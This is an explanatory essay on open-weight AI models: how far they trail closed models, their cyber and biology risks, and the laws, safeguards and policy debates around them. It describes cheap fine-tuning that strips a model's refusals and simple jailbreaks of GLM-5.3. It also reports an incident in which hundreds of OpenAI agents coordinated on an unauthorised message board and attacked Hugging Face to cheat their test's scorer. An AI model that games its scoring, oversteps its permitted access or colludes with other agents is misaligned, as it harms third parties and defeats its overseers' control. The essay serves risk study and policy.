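Open models are about three months behind closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

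A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry identified GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber tasks in October 2026.

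| Ability | Date of estimate | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

All these estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so public tests may make open models look better than they are. As Raschka notes, companies may also have had models with these abilities for some time before releasing them, and the gap doesn't include that time.

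For regulators, the gap means that a dangerous ability in a closed model will probably be available to everyone within months. Scaling therefore adds to the risk from open release, because the leading companies' largest training runs give a good idea of what anyone will be able to download half a year later.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic tried to use the gap this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this model is also very good at building complete attacks without human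 help.

In July AISI couldn't tell whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in the spring, but by December they had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the open model was about five months behind. Neither model completed the hardest network.

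If AI progress speeds up, a five-month gap will cover more new abilities than it does today, so defenders will have the same time to prepare for more kinds of attack.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the version the developer releases, while attackers can modify their copies.

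The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computation, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker and trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. It refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

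They compared the results with three open models from Chinese companies and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means a model that could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally outscored the other open models, though often only slightly. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. It was much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

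In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly for these reasons.

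OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the test was demanding, since few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get further.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in an open model's training text, but the model still did about as well on biology as a similar closed model trained without that reduction. This result is discouraging for developers who hope to make open models safe by leaving out dangerous knowledge. However, halving is mild filtering, and a stricter filter might work better.

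### Ordinary models in dangerous combinations

The same experiments show how an ordinary model can become part of a dangerous system. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and from its better use of a web browser. A browser is harmless by itself, and OpenAI didn't need to publish one with the weights because anyone can supply their own.

The main reason gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity tasks is that it was a poor agent. It managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up on promising approaches. Developers want to fix these weaknesses because they also make a model worse at office work. So ordinary progress on agents can make later models better at hacking, even if nobody trains them for it.

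Open models also make large combinations cheap. AISI estimated in July 2026 that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with the open model would cost as much as one with Opus. V4-Pro got less far on average. The saving is worth most to people who can practise in private, because many attempts on a real network would be more likely to attract attention.

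A developer that tests its model alone may find nothing wrong with it. The person who combines that model with other components knows what the resulting system can do, but may be anonymous and in another country.

### What open models could do in 2026

The conclusions about gpt-oss became outdated within a year. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would keep a human expert busy for roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

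| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 17 |
| Best American closed models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if somebody gave it initial access and told it to attack. The test network had no defenders watching it, and its designers had deliberately left a way through, so the result doesn't apply to a well-protected network such as a bank's.

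GLM-5.3 went further in a more realistic experiment with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish security fixes some time before the updates reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use this interval to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner, which would also protect users from attacks built with closed models.

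Several groups have found weak safeguards in these models even before anyone modifies them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which develops Claude, competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, but others report similar results for GLM-5.2. It refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did.

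It is less clear how much damage open models have done. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had become public in April.

Later that month, companies disclosed so many serious software flaws that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by the earlier view, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. The disclosures don't settle whether open models increase cyber risk, because defenders also disclose the flaws they find, and outsiders usually can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used. Lambert adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. With the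 Firefox flaws, for instance, a victim still has to visit the attacker's website.

### Does it matter if similar models already exist?

The best-known defence of open release is the marginal-risk argument, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out in 2024. They argued that critics should measure how much danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other software, after allowing for existing defences. On this view, banning a model that only explains what people can already find in a library would not make anyone safer. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't made this comparison.

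This was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2024, and OpenAI used the same reasoning for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models because a developer can do little after an open release.

The argument still holds for most open models, since the tenth-best adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do with the best. It is much weaker for an open model that takes the lead in a dangerous ability. In July 2026, Kimi K3 failed to produce the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. An open model that matched them would add a lot to what attackers can do, because they can't easily use a well-guarded closed model.

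In June, however, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. Kimi K3's results suggest that this conclusion was premature, because the restrictions on Mythos were still delaying malicious users' access to such tools, though only by a few months.

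Assessing only marginal risk also misses danger that builds up gradually. Suppose a regulator ignores any release that raises the best open model's score on a test of dangerous ability by less than 5 points. Six releases that each add 4 points would raise the score by 24 without triggering a review. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers consider the total risk as well as the increase. Each release also permanently raises the baseline, which makes the next one look safer.

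Total risk matters most in biology. Software companies can fix the flaws that an open model finds, so some of the added danger in cybersecurity is temporary. A new disease has no comparable fix, because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than a browser update.

In July 2025, OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology. CAISI found that by June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but open models may well have reached the level that OpenAI considered dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the gpt-oss experiment on the best open models of 2026, with the same effort to bring out their most dangerous capabilities.

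## What can the law do about models that anyone can download?

The law has most influence over an open model before its weights become public. Until then, a regulator deals with one company, which can still change the model or withhold it. Afterwards, the law can only regulate the websites that host copies, the businesses that use them and the people who do harm with them.

### Before the weights are public

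Developers of open models can meet some of the duties in current AI laws as easily as other developers, such as testing a model, documenting it and protecting its weights from theft until release. They can also report accidents, but only the ones they hear about. They can't control private copies, so a law that required them to would effectively ban open release.

Safety tests have to account for how other people will modify the model. A regulator could require developers to make the most dangerous version of a model they can and test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Removing safeguards is cheap. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional estimate that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

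A law could also require a gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Eleven days is enough for a quick round of tests, but software companies would need longer to fix the flaws such a model can find.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

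Developers can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous things. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates this as one of the most durable defences for open models, since users can't reactivate an ability the model never had.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text about dangerous biology from some of the training sets. Their filter first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the 92% of documents that contained too few of them. A small AI classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version of the filter removed every document that the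 word list had flagged, without using the classifier.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing kind of text, as an attacker might. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly broke the best alternative safeguard. This is useful because companies often retrain open models on their own documents and could accidentally disable a fragile safeguard.

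Filtering didn't stop the models from answering well when a question came with a passage containing the dangerous information. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text, helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it. That is less reassuring if the model can explain or combine passages that the person doesn't understand.

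The attack also took only 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at the chip price used earlier, and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The same fraction of a $100 million training run would cost about $55,000, and a well-funded group could easily spend more than that. The attacker would still have to collect suitable text, which may be the harder part for the most dangerous subjects.

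It isn't clear how well these results apply to leading models. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes encouraging earlier work in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that larger models might instead need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. OpenAI found that halving some of the biological data made little difference, which also suggests that a light filter isn't enough.

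Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. Most users would never notice if a model had no information about making viruses more infectious. But a model that can't recognise a security flaw can't help a programmer fix one, and nobody has shown that a filter can separate material useful for attack from material useful for defence. Even in biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filters make mistakes, work poorly across the many languages on the internet, and must classify text whose harmfulness depends on context.

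Legislators could therefore require developers to filter a short list of biological subjects out of their training data and disclose how they did it. By 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

### The European exemption for open-source models

Under the EU AI Act, providers that release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. *Navigating the AI Act*, by the accountancy firm BDO, explains that legislators wanted to encourage research and innovation and thought that open models already provide transparency. Providers must still comply with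 copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

A model that is free to download doesn't automatically qualify for the exemption. The Act doesn't define open source, as the law firm Orrick notes in *The EU AI Act* (2024), but one of its recitals describes a licence that lets people openly share the model and freely use and modify it. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. According to another law firm, Slaughter and May, they also rule out licences that require a company to get further permission once it has more than a certain number of users.

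The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Published weights can partly replace paperwork, because other companies can examine the model themselves, but they don't replace a risk assessment. Recital 112 of the Act stresses early notice of open models that pose systemic risk, since the provider may find it harder to comply after release.

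The result is a fairly sensible division. A university that publishes a small model has little paperwork, while a company that publishes one of the world's most capable models has the same duties as a company that sells access to one. But the division depends on the computation threshold, so it becomes less sensible as algorithms improve and dangerous models need less computation. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would have to do so before publication to prevent any harm.

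### Websites and computing companies

Most people get open models from a few large websites, so a rule for those sites would reach many users at little cost. Legislators could make the sites label each model with the older model it came from, ask for a safety report on the most capable ones, and remove a model if a court ordered it. The sites could also refuse versions advertised as free of safeguards.

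Removing a model from hosting sites would mainly inconvenience casual users. People who already have the file can share it directly or upload it to a site in another country. Websites can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A required delay before the first upload would do more good than removal afterwards, because no other copies exist yet.

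The largest open models need more chips than most users own, so many users rent computing power or pay another company to run the model. Checks on those companies' large customers would restore some of the control the developer gave up. These checks would not stop attackers who have their own chips, and they would cover fewer people as smaller models become more capable.

### American policy since 2024

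American federal policy has mostly left open models alone. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models for risks without restricting the ones then available. NTIA (2024) valued open weights because they let small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals adapt advanced AI. It also wanted the government to keep evaluating the evidence and preserve the option of restricting some kinds of weights later. Its advice therefore gives little support for opposing all restrictions on the much more capable models of 2026.

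The Biden administration later introduced export controls on model weights, but only for closed models, as the legal website Just Security notes. The Trump administration also restricted only closed models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The next day Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, as another Lawfare article reports. The government later removed the controls.

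The White House also left open models out of its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI before release, which officials showed to companies in August but did not publish (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). A company that takes part gives the government 30 days to review a model and restricts its own employees' access in the meantime. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering adding open models, which would affect American developers such as Meta and Nvidia. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) doubted that Chinese companies would have any reason to cooperate, since the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill.

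California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are stricter as written. They apply however a developer releases its model, so an American company that published a frontier model's weights would have to follow the same rules as Anthropic or OpenAI. But an efficient open model can stay below the laws' compute threshold, and neither state has much power over a company in Beijing.

### Chinese models in American companies

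On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open models. They compared these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

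The investigation examined three companies. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food-delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an outside developer recognised the underlying model.

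Airbnb told Reuters that it runs mostly on American models, but the use of Chinese models is common. In AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Reuters disclosed that its parent company uses Qwen and noted that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

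- Build up American open models that can compete with the Chinese ones.
- Set a standard for recording where a model came from.
- Require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Test Chinese models systematically.

The Trump administration has considered a milder rule, which would make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models.

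Removal could be slow partly because nobody knows where all the models are. A developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. Airbnb and DoorDash never paid a Chinese developer, so sales records wouldn't show that they use Chinese models. Replacing a model also takes work, because the new one may respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to test the whole system again. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months.

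But DoorDash also said it could move most other uses almost immediately. This weakens the comparison with Huawei, because engineers had to take Huawei's equipment down from towers. The bill of materials looks like the most useful recommendation, since a company that knows which models it has can usually replace them fairly fast.

The chairmen also worry that Chinese developers will charge more or restrict access once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms could disqualify a model from the EU's open-source exemption. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does, so customers are more likely to lose access to future versions than to the one they have.

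Rules about which models American companies can use do not stop criminals. The chairmen cite a wave of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not have affected that attack, or a similar one on an American bank. Airbnb might switch to American open models if they were better, but attackers could use those models too.

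China's government could do much more to limit the spread of the best open models, and it may be starting to. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that officials are moving towards a system in which developers could release basic models freely and frontier models after a security review, but would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China. This would slow the spread of dangerous abilities everywhere. It would also confirm the chairmen's fear that foreign companies might lose access to new versions, giving American customers another reason to want an alternative.

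### The case for openness and the case for limits

Supporters of openness want customers to have more than three or four suppliers to choose from. In June 2026, every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access because of a dispute between one company and one government, which is good evidence for the supporters' view. A business with its own copy of an open model could have carried on. Competition also keeps prices down, as the American companies in the House investigation found.

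Research is another strong reason. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could attack them and look for weaknesses, which nobody can do properly through a company's website. Outside inspection won't find every fault, but it is better than relying on the developer alone.

Those who want limits put more weight on what can't be undone. Most users of an open model are honest, but that doesn't help much if one group can use it to start an epidemic. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take this view furthest in their 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy. They want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and requiring technical safeguards.

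Opponents reply that long-term control would be very intrusive. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Inspectors looking for a model would have to search ordinary computers.

The strength of the cases for openness and for limits depends on what a model can do. The benefits of openness easily outweigh the risks if the model just writes better advertisements. The case for limits is much stronger if it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, because competition and research don't require everyone to have that ability. A law that treats all open models alike will therefore be too strict or too lax for many of them.

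### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, took a third position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that misuse of AI could be catastrophic, but thinks governments can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability and should use that time to prepare defences.

As matching an existing model gets cheaper, it becomes harder every year to keep a particular ability from terrorists. Toner compares this to what would happen if a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

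Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between the first clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Governments can lengthen it by delaying open releases for a limited time, or by testing closed models earlier and better so that the warning comes sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argued for more work on adaptation, since limiting the spread of AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and gets harder as more developers become able to build it.

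Most of the defences Toner suggests don't require AI. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security and plan how to recover from a major cyberattack. They could require firms that make DNA to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences. They could also stockpile protective equipment and build factories that can quickly produce new vaccines. These measures work equally well whether an attacker uses an American or a Chinese model. DNA screening, for example, doesn't depend on knowing which model a customer consulted.

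The main difficulty is the short time available to prepare. Toner wrote of a buffer of months or years, but GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by less than five months. Companies that act quickly could fix thousands of software flaws in that time, but it is far too short to develop a vaccine for a whole family of viruses or retrain the staff of every small water company. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, and by mid-2026 open models may have caught up with the closed models that prompted that warning.

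Toner admits that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. The approach also focuses on misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

Delaying the release of open models helps only if someone uses the time to prepare defences. Legislators could require developers of closed models to tell the government as soon as a test reveals a dangerous new ability. Work on defences would begin once the government received the report, with money and staff set aside in advance, and any delay on open models with the same ability would last for a fixed period. This would work best if China had a similar rule. American and Chinese experts have discussed cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals in a long-running dialogue organised by Brookings and Tsinghua University.

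### Policies each side could accept

The two camps could agree on more than their public arguments suggest.

| Policy | Supporters of openness | Supporters of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences, such as DNA screening | Yes | Yes, but not as a replacement for limits |
| Tests of a deliberately modified copy before release | Yes, if only the most capable models need them | Yes, as a minimum |
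| Filtering of a few biological subjects | Probably, if the list stays short | Yes, along with other safeguards |
| A delay of a few months for models with new dangerous abilities | Perhaps, if it has a fixed end | Yes, if regulators can extend it |
| Public money for open models | Yes | Only for models that pass the tests |
| A permanent ban on publishing some models | No | Yes, for the most dangerous |
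| A licence to possess a capable model | No | Some would |

Toner's position fits the first four rows and conflicts with the last two. The hardest case is a model that tests show could help a novice cause an epidemic, when defences are still years away. A fixed delay would end before the defences were ready. If the developer is in a country that enforces a ban, refusing publication delays the risk until another developer catches up, which on recent evidence could happen within months. Even a few months may be worthwhile in biology, and a government could reasonably refuse publication there while allowing it for a model whose main danger is finding software flaws that companies can fix.

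## Could general ability arise from many systems working together?

Each route described so far leads to a single capable system that somebody trains, copies or publishes. General ability might also come from a network of AI systems that divide up the work, even if none of them is general by itself. Genewein and colleagues list such collectives among their pathways, but the idea is older than today's AI agents.

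### Drexler's AI services

The best-known early version of this idea comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler objected to the common picture of advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. Companies mostly sold AI that performed particular tasks, such as translating text or recognising images, and Drexler called these tasks services. Several simple services can be combined into a complex one, and some services only coordinate others.

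AI can also take over the work of developing new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". Suppose a shipping company wants software that predicts delays at ports, and nothing on the market does this. One system would clarify the request, another would suggest a design, others would build and test it, and another would collect users' complaints for the next version. Each could be limited to its own job, but together they could add a new ability whenever somebody needed one.

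Drexler thought such services would be easier to control than a single AGI. A translation system can contain a great deal of knowledge about the world and still only translate. Its developers can test it thoroughly before selling it, because it doesn't rewrite itself. Drexler expected advanced services to arrive before general agents and saw little reason to build general agents at all. That prediction has not held up well. Companies found that one general model could translate, write code and search the web, and they now sell it as an agent that can work by itself for hours.

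### How four limited agents could write a financial report

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, brought the idea up to date for AI agents. They work at Google DeepMind, and they use "patchwork AGI" for a network of agents that are each below AGI but have complementary skills and tools. Their example is a financial analysis:

1. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
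2. Agent B, which can search the web, finds market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

B can't run the analysis and D can't find the filings, so no agent could produce the report alone. To be general, the network would also have to handle tasks other than financial reports, which it could do by changing which agents work together. For a question about a medical treatment, A could keep C and D and replace B with an agent that searches clinical trials. With enough kinds of agent and a reliable way to find the right ones, the network could handle most tasks that people can.

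This leaves A with the hardest job. It has to understand an unfamiliar request, split it sensibly and notice when a result is wrong, and these skills are a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. If only a general model can do this, the network can't become an AGI unless it already contains one.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network might not need a central coordinator if agents can find and hire one another directly. Shared technical standards make this easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers communicate. Agents could also hire people for physical jobs or specialist questions. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the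 work.

### Are specialists worth having?

The economic argument for this route is that a leading model costs too much for routine work. Suppose it costs $1 per task, and specialists can do 90% of the tasks for 5 cents each. A company that sends only the remaining 10% to the leading model pays about 15 cents per task on average. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds some engineering reasons. An agent with too many tools often performs worse, and developers can test or replace a specialist without changing the rest of the system.

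But a network can save money without being able to do anything new. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues could fairly say that no single model came close to the full range of human skills, and that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take people more than three hours. By late 2026, a leading model with a browser and a way to run code could do every step of the financial report. Many "collectives" are now copies of one model with different instructions. Copies can work in parallel and check each other, but they tend to miss the same things.

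Experiments suggest that teams of agents improve performance on some tasks and substantially reduce it on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same tools and total computation.

| Task | Team's score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | 80.8% higher |
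| Web browsing, with agents communicating directly | 9.2% higher |
| Planning in which each step constrains the next | 39% to 70% lower |

A financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, but a plan isn't. Agents also lose information whenever they summarise their work for one another. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

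Kim and colleagues found that extra agents generally made results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The 45% figure is rough because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) similarly reports that splitting office tasks between a planner and an executor helped mainly with the harder tasks, and that the benefit shrank as models got stronger.

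Some evidence points the other way. In *PublicAgent* (2025), specialised agents improved data analysis even for the strongest model in the study, but that model was gpt-oss-120b, which the best models of 2026 have far surpassed. *ST-Bench* (2026) tested ten multi-agent systems on scientific data analysis, and nine beat a single GPT-5 agent. The best scored 32 out of 100, compared with 11 for GPT-5. The nine did better mostly because they produced usable results for more of the questions, and those results were about as accurate as GPT-5's.

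Agents are therefore becoming less dependent on specialist partners, but groups can still be important. Kim and colleagues gave each team no more computation than a single agent, so their experiment tests whether a team uses a fixed amount of computation better. A real network can use far more computation than any one agent, and can keep working after some of its members stop.

### The OpenAI agents that found each other

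The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what a large group of agents can do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

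OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so the group looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test. It attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

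The group developed a rough organisation. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Agents claimed ownership of shared resources and asked others to hold off using them. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

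More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack soon joined in. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined to help the group's research into cheating.

The incident is strong evidence that a group can take up a harmful project that nobody assigned to it, and fairly good evidence that a group can achieve more than its members could separately. But it is weak evidence for a patchwork AGI. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The group benefited from its size, time and shared information, without needing specialists with complementary skills. All its work concerned hacking and cheating, so the incident is little evidence of how broad a group's abilities could be.

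The causes are also uncertain. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they were so willing to help, but the investigation didn't cover it. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

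### Why regulators can't test each model alone

A safety test of one model can't show what a thousand copies will do together. Regulators could require developers to test large groups of copies before release, including in situations where the copies could break the rules. This would be expensive, but this approach suits the collectives that exist today. It works less well for a network of different agents because there are too many combinations to test. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

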